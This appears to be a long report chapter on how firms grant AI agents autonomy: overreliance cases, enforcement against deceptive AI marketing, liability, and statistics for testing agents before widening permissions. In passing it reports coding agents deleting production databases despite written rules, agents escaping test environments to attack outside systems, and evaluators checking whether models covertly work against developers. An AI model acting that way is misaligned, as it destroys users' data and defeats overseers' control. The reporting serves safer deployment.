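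Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI's models, had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

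Klarna, which deployed the system, made the best-known claims in this case after collecting a month of its own data. It may well have believed vendors' claims before that, but the figure of 700 can't have persuaded it to adopt a system it was already running. That figure is more likely to have influenced other firms, since OpenAI published Klarna's experience as a customer success story.

Klarna also did not withdraw the assistant's autonomy. The assistant continued to answer most chats, and in late 2025 the company said it did the work of 853 staff. Klarna corrected its staffing plan by making it easier for customers to reach a person, which probably reduced the harm from bad answers.

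Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said call volumes were actually rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologized, and admitted that its assessment hadn't adequately considered all the relevant business factors.

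The bank's own figure should have raised doubts. At 38 hours a week, 45 full-time staff work 1,710 hours, so each of the 2,000 avoided calls would have had to take about 51 minutes to free up that much time. The jobs may have included other work, and the bank may have had other reasons to cut them, but the number of avoided calls couldn't justify the decision by itself.

The bank relied too heavily on its own estimate of what the bot had saved. As in Klarna's case, the public record doesn't show what a vendor had promised, and the bank kept the bot. Applying the four questions to the bot's permissions is of little use here, because the disputed decision was about how many people to employ. A firm can misjudge that number even if its bot can only answer the phone.

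Both cases resemble Gartner's account of buyers who had expected to cut staff. They suggest that a firm's confidence in an AI system may first affect its hiring plans. Those plans then affect supervision, because a firm that has cut its support team has fewer people to take over from the system or review its answers.

### What failure reports leave out

No deployer in these five cases publicly named a vendor's claim that had led it to widen a particular permission, though Crane came closest. Claims may still have influenced these decisions without being mentioned. People don't usually record why they chose a setting, and a founder considering legal action has reasons to emphasize some causes over others. But the best-known failures are not enough to show that marketing leads to excessive access.

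Counting failures alone wouldn't show whether bold vendor claims contribute to them. Suppose vendors made bold claims about the agents in 90,000 deployments and cautious claims about those in another 10,000, and one deployment in a thousand failed in both groups. Bold claims would precede 90 of the 100 failures, even though they had made no difference. Researchers would also need to know how many deployments of each kind went well, and nobody publishes those numbers.

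Public reports probably also overrepresent dramatic deletions and underrepresent slow or embarrassing failures. Crane's post had received more than 6.8 million views by the time ABC News covered it, helped by the nine seconds and the written apology. An agent that sends wrong refunds unnoticed for six months is less newsworthy, though it may cost more. Large firms may settle such problems privately, while founders of small firms have a social media audience and a reason to use it.

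Incident databases have the same problems. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists three reports for the PocketOS deletion and three for Cursor's support bot. Much of the press coverage of the PocketOS deletion repeats Crane's post, so the three reports aren't three independent accounts. Reports can also add errors. Leib's article calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", which treats two companies as one when the main dispute is over what each was responsible for.

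Early reports of an incident can remain in circulation after they have been corrected. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organization's AI incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. An AI system wrote the summary, which is dated the day Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data. A researcher who estimated the cost of agent failures from entries like this would overestimate it.

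Individual cases are better evidence about how failures happen. Two deletions are enough to show that an agent can ignore a written rule and can have access to live data that nobody at the deployer knowingly granted. Under pressure, Replit and Railway both promised to change what an agent could reach or how easily a customer could undo its actions. A deployer can ask about those features before signing a contract.

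Both deployers remained enthusiastic about AI after the failures. Lemkin went back to building on Replit the day after he reported the deletion, and soon predicted that tools of this kind were "gonna be awesome" within months. Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would go on using it every day. A more cautious product page probably wouldn't stop customers from using agents if losing a database doesn't, but it might lead them to keep an approval step, which would have mattered more in both cases.

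Incident reports would be much more useful for this question if they recorded the approval setting at the time, along with the facts a good survey of buyers would collect. For PocketOS, the setting alone would show whether anyone had the chance to stop the request.

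## Legal action against deceptive AI claims

Jer Crane believed that his vendors' marketing had misled him about how well PocketOS was protected. In the United States, the main rule against misleading marketing is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and doesn't have to prove that a vendor meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on a claim. The agency can therefore act when a customer's own complaint would be hard to prove, but its case records rarely show what buyers did because of a claim.

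### Deception, substantiation and puffery

Under the FTC's 1983 test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about the product, such as whether to buy it or how to use it. A misleading claim that persuades a shop to drop an approval step could therefore be unlawful even if the shop would have bought the agent anyway.

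The FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement gives, so accurate small print doesn't necessarily excuse a misleading headline. It also considers the audience, judging a claim aimed at doctors by how a reasonable doctor would understand it. By the same logic, the FTC might expect an IT administrator, but not the owner of a small shop, to look up an agent's approval settings.

Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must have before making a factual claim. The amount required depends partly on how much harm a false claim would do and how expensive the evidence would be to get. If an advertisement cites evidence, as in "tests show 98% accuracy", the advertiser must have at least that evidence. A vendor breaks this rule if it had no reasonable basis for a claim when it made it, even if the claim later proves true. The rule suits AI agents because a new agent's error rate may be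 unknown at launch, and the rule makes the company that wants to advertise a rate pay to measure it.

The duty doesn't apply to puffery, which is praise too vague for the law to treat as a factual claim. Context can change whether a phrase counts as puffery. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became a factual claim when the company ran it alongside specific comparisons with Pizza Hut's sauce and dough.

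By that standard, Salesforce's "limitless digital labor force" is probably puffery, because nobody could test it. Replit's "The safest place for vibe coding" is harder to classify, since a rival could compare its own product's protections with Replit's. A user can test Microsoft's "You can step away," despite its informal wording, by checking what Cowork does after they leave.

Business buyers get some of this protection. *FTC files new AI washing case*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie, points out that businesses often buy AI products and that the FTC considers these buyers covered by its consumer protection authority. It cites the FTC's earlier case against Evolv, which sold AI weapon scanners to schools and other customers.

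A business can't sue under the FTC Act. It has to persuade the agency to act on its complaint, or sue for fraud, for breach of contract, or under a state statute. The contract may limit which of the vendor's statements the business can rely on. State statutes differ in whom they cover. Texas's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, for example, lets smaller companies sue but excludes business buyers with assets of $25 million or more.

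The FTC also has limited power to recover money. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, it usually has to show that a company broke a specific rule, such as the one on telemarketing, before a court will order refunds. A vendor that only exaggerates on its website may face little more than an order to stop.

### Accuracy claims without the evidence

DoNotPay advertised its subscription chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC treated the slogan as a claim that the product could replace a professional, rather than as puffery. It alleged that the company never tested whether the chatbot's legal documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and hired no attorneys to check its legal features.

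DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. A vendor that calls its agent a software engineer or a sales representative also compares it to a person, and the FTC could ask how the vendor tested that claim.

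Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that independent testing found only 53% on general-purpose content, slightly better than a coin toss. The detector's model had been trained to classify only academic writing, though Workado said it had also trained the model on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Benchmark scores for agents can similarly mislead buyers whose work differs from the test.

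In its Federal Register notice (2025), the FTC alleges that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate evidence for it when it made it. The second ground is easier to prove because the agency only has to examine the company's evidence, not establish the detector's true accuracy. The FTC's final order forbids Workado from advertising the effectiveness of its AI detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance one year after the order and annually for three more years.

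Pieces Technologies makes an AI product that summarizes patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes for doctors and nurses. The company advertised to hospitals that the product had a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false or misleading statement generated by an AI.) In 2024, the Texas Attorney General concluded that the company's metrics were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces patient data in real time.

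Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. That much review is very expensive, and most hospitals couldn't do it before signing a contract, so they would have had to trust the vendor's figure or somebody else's audit.

Pieces settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the state. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the company must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by its error rate. According to Healthcare Dive, the company said the agreement was not a financial settlement. It also said the state's press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement.

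As one term of the agreement, Pieces committed to making sure that hospital staff know how far they should rely on its tools, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*. That information would be more useful to a nurse deciding whether to reread a summary than a corrected advertisement that only the hospital's purchasing department sees.

### Automation done by people

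Presto Automation sold restaurants a system called Presto Voice that took spoken orders at drive-throughs. Between October 2022 and May 2023, the company told investors in five filings that the product eliminated human order taking. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, found that off-site workers, including some in the Philippines and India, entered every order in the first version that ran on Presto's own technology (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). In a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders.

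Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed in by a worker overseas counted as automated. Even by that definition, the average was only 85% across restaurants using Presto's own technology, as the company disclosed in December 2023, so staff stepped in three times as often as a 95% rate would imply. A shop that sees a similar rate for a refund agent can ask the vendor whose interventions it left out.

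Presto's executives knew about the human workers. In January 2023, one objected that the company was giving investors an accuracy figure without telling them that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its disclosures late that year, after learning that the SEC was investigating. In January 2025, the SEC ordered the company to stop violating the law but imposed no fine after considering its poor finances. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

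Prosecutors made a similar allegation in the criminal case over Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any online store after a single tap. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, founder Albert Saniger told investors that the app could "transact online without human intervention". Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center made the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly told one investor that the rate was above 90% and restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the actual rate.

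Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. The SEC filed a parallel civil case. According to its notice, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), he raised over $42 million, and the agency wants him to repay the gains, pay penalties and be barred from running a public company. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and none of the allegations has been proved.

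Both cases concern investors, whom US law protects more fully than it protects business customers. A company that sells securities must not make materially false statements or omit facts needed to keep its other statements from misleading people. The provision the SEC used against Presto covers negligence, so the agency didn't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive.

These duties also apply to deployers, such as a listed company that tells shareholders its agents run customer support. In *Agent Washing*, Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel warn that such a company can get into trouble by exaggerating an agent's autonomy or by saying too little about its failures and need for oversight. They advise against marketing an action as autonomous if the agent needs approval to take it. All three are partners at a law firm that sells this kind of advice, but following their rule would have made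 several product pages in this field clearer.

Customers can benefit from disclosures meant for investors. Starting in late 2023, a restaurant could see in Presto's filings how many orders people were entering. A privately held vendor such as Nate has no comparable filings.

### Promises of autonomy

The case most closely related to agents is against Air AI, which sold business coaching along with a "conversational AI" for making and answering sales calls. In its complaint, the FTC (2025) quotes the company as promising that the product could "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications", do a full-time employee's entire job, and work with "zero management".

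The FTC alleged that the product often couldn't place calls to businesses, schedule appointments or take down email addresses, and that some customers who had paid never got access to it. Customers who did get access had to write answers in advance for every question a caller might ask. One customer had bought a license to resell the product and spent months preparing a test agent for a building company. The agent read private parts of the script aloud, hung up on people, and made up answers about floor plans. He decided he couldn't show it to his client. His test kept the building company from relying on the vendor's claim, but he had already paid for the license.

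Most of the complaint, however, is about money. Air AI allegedly promised large earnings and full refunds that it rarely paid, and the FTC said some customers lost as much as $250,000. The company agreed to a settlement with an $18 million judgment, but it and its operators owe only $50,000 because they couldn't pay the full amount. The FTC has asked a federal court in Arizona to approve the order, which also bans Air AI from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any product.

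California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla, by far the largest company in these cases, of misleading advertising that began in May 2021. The DMV said the name Tesla used for its driver assistance features suggested that its cars could drive themselves. Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* reports that, according to the DMV, the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles then and still can't.

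After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge agreed that using "Autopilot" for these features was misleading and unlawful. The ruling, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), described the name as part of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's California manufacturing and sales licenses for 30 days. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the department adopted the findings in December 2025 but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name before it would suspend the sales license.

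Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (February 2026). The ruling is consistent with Teoh's telephone survey, in which "Autopilot" produced riskier answers than any other name. It followed a contested hearing, whereas the three FTC cases and the cases against Presto and Pieces were settled without a trial to test the evidence.

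Sometimes the advertised capability doesn't exist. In August 2026 the FTC issued orders totaling $930,000 against Cox Media Group and other companies over a marketing service that supposedly used AI to listen to people's conversations through their devices. Exaggerated claims are harder to prosecute than invented ones, because the agency has to show how far a real product falls short.

### Whether any case turned on access

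Investigators in these cases asked whether claims misled people into paying, investing or trusting a product. They did not need to show in any of them that a buyer had granted more access or autonomy.

Some buyers had nevertheless given these products substantial access. Hospitals sent Pieces live patient records. Presto's system could connect to restaurants' ordering software. Nate's app handled shoppers' billing and shipping details, while prosecutors say contractors unknown to the shoppers completed the purchases. The authorities could have asked whether a hospital would have shared less data, or had staff check more summaries, if Pieces had advertised a higher error rate. The Texas settlement comes closest to addressing this because it deals with how much staff should rely on the product, but it doesn't establish how much they did.

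The law allows a case about claims that led customers to give an AI agent wider permissions, because a claim is material if it affects how people use a product. Testimony from an administrator who turned off approvals after reading a product page would help prove materiality. But the FTC doesn't need such testimony, because it can usually presume that explicit claims about a product's central features matter to buyers. Existing cases are therefore good evidence that some vendors have made false claims about autonomy and reliability, but very weak evidence that such claims lead to wider permissions.

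### The FTC's change of direction

In September 2024 the FTC announced a group of AI cases that included DoNotPay and Rytr, an AI writing tool. The agency objected to Rytr because customers could use it to generate fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the developer of a general-purpose tool shouldn't be liable just because other people might use it to deceive. By the end of 2025 he was chairman, and the FTC had vacated the Rytr order, calling it legally unsound and a burden on innovation.

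The FTC still pursued deceptive AI advertising. It had voted 5–0 to act against DoNotPay, with Ferguson writing a concurring statement, and it brought the Air AI case under his leadership. Perkins Coie expected cases like Air AI to continue because they rely on established law. A vendor is still responsible for its own false statements, but the FTC is less willing to hold it responsible for false statements made by its customers.

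At a Reuters event in September 2026, Ferguson went further on agents, saying that companies can't escape responsibility by blaming an agent for what they told it to do. He said that when someone gives a tool an instruction and it carries it out, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, adds that Ferguson criticized companies for describing agents as if they were people. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports the same position. This is the chairman's reading of existing law, and no court has tested it.

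On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The investigation began during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. The investigation does not mean that any company broke the law.

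Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency was also looking into METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizon measurements, and expected to demand information within weeks. The inquiry reportedly concerns controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and agents that got out of test environments. Advertising isn't among the reported topics, but safety assurances could become relevant. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC can enforce public commitments such as those leading developers made at the White House that week. If a company publicly promises a safeguard and doesn't provide it, the promise may be deceptive.

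### Rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices protects only consumers. A narrower directive on misleading advertising protects business buyers, and it allows national courts and authorities to require advertisers to prove their factual claims. EU law allows ordinary exaggeration in advertising, much as American law does.

The UK also treats consumers and businesses differently. Since April 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. Older regulations cover misleading advertising to businesses and don't give the authority that power. The UK's advertising code, which an industry-funded body enforces, requires advertisers to hold evidence before they publish a factual claim. A shop buying a refund agent would get stronger protection in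 all three places if the law treated it as a consumer.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with reliance. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, vendors will have to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, and deployers will have to follow those instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. High-risk uses include hiring and credit decisions, but an ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside the rules.

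### Does enforcement deter false claims?

The cases show that authorities can change the behavior of the companies they pursue. Presto corrected its figures before the SEC charged it. Tesla dropped a name it had defended for years when it faced a 30-day sales suspension in California. DoNotPay and Workado now need evidence for claims they used to make freely. A company that violates a final FTC order risks a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation.

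These cases may also make other vendors more careful about their claims. Lawyers such as Chandrasekhar and colleagues use the cases to persuade clients to document what they claim. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can count the advertisements that vendors decided not to run.

Critics can reply that action tends to come after customers have already made their decisions:

| Company | Claims began | Official action | Delay | Money owed so far |
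|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | Spring 2019 | Charges, April 2025 | About 6 years | None; case pending |
| Tesla | May 2021 | DMV decision, December 2025 | 4 years 7 months | None |
| Presto | November 2021 | SEC order, January 2025 | 3 years 2 months | None |
| Air AI | February 2023 | FTC complaint, August 2025 | 2 years 6 months | $50,000 |

AI agents change much faster than authorities rule on claims about them. Cognition introduced Devin less than three years before December 2026, and vendors have since replaced the models behind many agents several times. By the time an authority rules on a claim about an agent's reliability, the agent may no longer exist in that form, but permissions granted because of the claim may still be in force.

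The sums are also small, with the DoNotPay, Air AI and Cox orders totaling about $1.17 million. If an exaggeration earns a vendor an extra $1 million and has a 10% chance of leading to an order, the order would have to cost more than $10 million to make the exaggeration unprofitable on average. Prison is a much stronger deterrent, but prosecutors reserve it for alleged fraud on the scale of the Nate case, in which the founder is accused of faking nearly all of the automation.

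Apart from Tesla and Cox, the companies in these cases are small or little known. That may not mean regulators avoid large vendors, since big companies have lawyers who check advertisements and a startup may be more tempted to claim a capability it hasn't built. But most deployers buy agents from companies such as Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI, whose products exist and usually work. Those buyers are less likely to encounter a total fabrication than a claim that holds in the demonstration but holds less well for their own tasks, such as handling refunds. None of the FTC cases dealt with a claim of that kind from a major vendor.

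Enforcement may make advertising vaguer. Chandrasekhar and colleagues point out that a claim such as "assists with analysis" is hard to test, while "handles onboarding" can be compared with what the agent does. A cautious vendor could test the specific claim or replace it with the vague one, which is cheaper. If vendors chose the vague claim, buyers would see fewer figures, whether true or false. The Tesla ruling discourages vague claims because it condemned ambiguity itself, but it is one state's decision about cars, and a federal court might treat a name like "autonomous agent" differently.

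The threat of enforcement probably discourages vendors from claiming automation that does not exist. It is unlikely to do much about the moderate exaggerations that matter when organizations set an agent's permissions, such as claiming a 99.8% success rate when the actual rate is 98%.

### When the deployer has to pay

A rule that holds deployers responsible for their agents' actions affects the buyer's decision about how much autonomy to grant. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 because a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

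Liability gives deployers a reason to check vendor claims they might otherwise leave untested. Suppose an agent saves a shop $20 on each correct refund, and each mistake costs the shop $20 and the customer $480. If the shop bears only its own loss, letting the agent act alone pays at any success rate above 50%, so the shop has little reason to check the vendor's claim of 99.8%. If the shop must also compensate the customer, the required rate rises to 96.2%. If the agent's true rate were 90%, the shop would then lose an average of $32 per refund instead of gaining $16, and a trial that revealed this would be worth paying for.

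The incentive is weaker if wronged customers rarely complain. If only one in ten does, the shop's expected loss per mistake falls from $500 to $68, and the required success rate drops to about 77%. Public enforcement can help because an agency can act for many customers who each lost too little to sue.

Organizations that deploy AI agents also make advertising claims about them. A shop that tells its customers "our AI agent gets every refund right" is making its own factual claim, and the vendor's product page may not count as a reasonable basis for it. Anyone who bought Air AI's license to resell the product would have had the same problem if they repeated the claim of "zero management".

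Making deployers pay could give vendors less reason to be careful, and it adds to the risk that, in Sweeney's view, vendors already shift to customers. Liability works best when each side is responsible for what it controls: the shop for its credentials, refund limits and approval rules, and the vendor for what it said about the agent. Liability could also encourage under-reliance, because a shop that fears a lawsuit may keep checking refunds that no longer need it.

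Zweifel-Keegan reports that law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate hacking laws are poorly equipped to cover AI agents, though he accepts that agents don't act independently of their creators. The main federal hacking statute requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally. If a firm's agent broke into another company's system without anyone at the firm intending it, the firm might escape liability under that statute but still face a consumer protection case.

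Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in practice need logs of who authorized each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. No FTC rule requires these logs, but a deployer that expects to be held responsible for its agent has good reason to keep them. They would show who widened a permission and when. If they also recorded the reason, investigators could see whether anyone had cited a vendor's claim.

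## Testing a claim before granting access

A shop can measure its vendor's success rate on its own refunds in weeks, whereas a regulator's ruling on that rate may take years. The shop's measurement will also reflect its own policy, billing tool and customers.

In *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, Reeve and Behrens advise firms to build a way of measuring performance first, and to avoid vendors who won't let them test with their own data. They also argue that for most business processes, firms must check every output if reliability is below 99%. That is too sweeping, because the break-even rate depends on what a mistake costs. It was 95% in one of the earlier refund examples and 99.6% in another. The shop should work out its own threshold before the trial, so that nobody is tempted to adjust it to fit the result.

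### Running the trial

The shop starts by drawing a few hundred past refunds at random, since a vendor or an enthusiastic manager would tend to pick tidy ones. Staff can add known frauds and disputed charges to look for weaknesses, but they should count those results separately, because hand-picked cases don't show how often the agent fails in ordinary work. They also need to remove everything added to each ticket after the clerk first saw it, or the agent may copy the clerk's decision from later in the thread.

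Next, the agent handles these cases, and then new ones as they arrive, while the system blocks every outside effect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls this shadow mode. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) treats it as the most important discipline in its 90-day plan for smaller companies. Shadow mode can expose missing data, needless escalations and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. The shop should enforce the block through the agent's credentials, since an agent can ignore a written instruction. However, customers never see the agent's replies in shadow mode, so the shop doesn't learn how an angry customer or a fraudster would respond to them.

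People then grade the agent's decision and the clerk's decision on the same ticket, in the same format and without knowing which is which. Hiding the source keeps the graders' opinions of AI out of the scores, and grading both decisions gives the shop an error rate for its clerks as well as for the agent. A language model is a poor substitute for these graders because Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

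Graders should record what each error would have cost, whether the shop could have reversed it and whether anyone would have noticed. Suppose one agent makes 12 errors of $10 each in 300 refunds, and another makes two in the same number, one of them for $4,000. The second agent has the better success rate, but the shop would prefer the first because its errors total only $120.

If the results are good enough, the shop widens permissions one class of action at a time. It might begin with refunds under $50 on returned goods, then raise the limit, and leave disputed charges with a clerk until last. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends deciding which of the agent's actions need review before they are taken, which need it after, and which don't need it at all. It also advises keeping logs of everything the agent does for at least the length of the rollout.

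*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers a formal way to decide how much to automate. An organization sets the highest error rate it will accept among answers released without review, and the highest chance it will accept of choosing a rule that exceeds that rate. The method uses experts' grades from a pilot to test several candidate rules at once, then picks the passing rule that automates the most. For the shop, the candidates could be refund limits of $50, $100 and $200. Testing them together matters because if the shop tested many limits separately, one would probably pass by luck.

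*The Integrator Advantage* is stricter and lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid altogether. A small firm with nobody to run a trial might do well to follow that advice. But it would rule out even a $20 refund, and a firm that has measured its agent's errors and capped its losses has less need for such a broad ban.

### How many clean trials are enough

If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly *e*^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a mistake, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 refunds takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

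| Refund example | Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 refunds a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check costs $3, a mistake $60 | 5% | 60 | 2 days |
| A success saves $20, a mistake costs $500 | 3.8% | 78 | 2 to 3 days |
| A success saves $20, a mistake costs $5,000 | 0.4% | 750 | 3 weeks |
| One failure in 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 months |
| One failure in 10,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 2½ years |

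Limiting the agent's credentials to $500 therefore cuts the trial from about 750 refunds to 78.

Requiring a trial with no errors is a strict test. An agent that is right 99.8% of the time has only a 22% chance of handling 750 refunds without a mistake, so the shop would usually reject an agent that deserved to pass. A longer trial can allow for a few errors. The upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7/*n* with one failure and about 6.3/*n* with two.

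The shop can't restart the count after each failure, though. An agent that fails 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting its first 60 refunds right. If the shop restarts the count after every mistake, the same agent will eventually get 60 in a row, on average after a little over 400 refunds.

Some methods let testers look at results as they arrive. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes one that keeps a running upper bound on the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. Testing can stop when the bound drops below a limit set in advance.

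The 3/*n* rule requires independent trials. If the shop runs the same refund 3,000 times, it learns mostly about that refund. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about AI developers' published results, some of which count repeated attempts at a single task. It also warns against reading much into a reported 0% failure rate when the number of trials isn't given. Zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

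Drug researchers have long used the rule for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they can apply it separately to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. Likewise, if only 30 of the shop's 3,000 clean trials involved disputed charges, the bound is about 10% for disputed charges, compared with 0.1% overall. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that readers of the phrase "no serious adverse effects" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the shop's graders would catch only half of the agent's mistakes, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

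A trial is unlikely to reveal rare, costly errors. An error that costs $50,000 and happens once in 10,000 refunds costs the shop an average of $5 per refund, more than the $3 check, but a trial of 3,000 refunds would have a 74% chance of missing it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many failure-free tests a regulator should want if it starts from even odds that the model is safe and considers deploying an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need at least 915 if an unsafe model would cause harm in 1% of trials, but 92,097 if it would do so in 0.01%. It would be cheaper for the shop to have the billing system refuse any payment above $500, which removes the need to test how often the agent would pay out $50,000.

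### When the model or the work changes

A trial is evidence about the version of the agent tested. A new model may do better on average and still misread a clause in the refund policy that the old one handled correctly, so the shop can't count the old version's clean trials toward the new version's total.

A test can also use the existing model as a baseline. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes replaying past cases with a new model, which receives the recorded results of the old model's searches and makes no live calls, so staff can see where the two reach different verdicts. The paper suggests running a batch of 50 cases, but even if all 50 verdicts matched, the models could still differ in up to 6% of cases. Replay also can't show what happens if the new model tries to look up something the old one didn't. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which uses robots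 as its case study, describes giving the old and new versions the same live inputs while only the old one acts. For refunds, people would need to grade only the cases on which the versions disagreed, plus a sample of the rest in case both made the same mistake.

None of this works if the buyer doesn't know that the vendor has changed the model. The buyer can ask for a contract that requires notice of updates, or one that lets it stay on a fixed version until it has finished testing the new one.

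Changes in the work can be just as important and harder to spot. A new returns policy or a holiday rush brings cases that were rare in the sample. Fraudsters change the work on purpose. Once they find a story that persuades the agent to pay, they will use it again, and a failure that was almost absent from last year's refunds may become common within days.

### Who tests the vendors

An organization can't inspect how a vendor trained its model. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators do some of this inspection inside the companies. Anthropic announced in October that METR would get employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

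A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its assessment, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects the other assessors' terms.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What it may publish |
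|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Its findings, minus redactions in categories agreed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models |
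| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic has been giving evaluators better terms for publishing their findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review, though Anthropic made no redactions. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator that publishes such disagreements is more useful to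 buyers than one that only confirms the company's claims.

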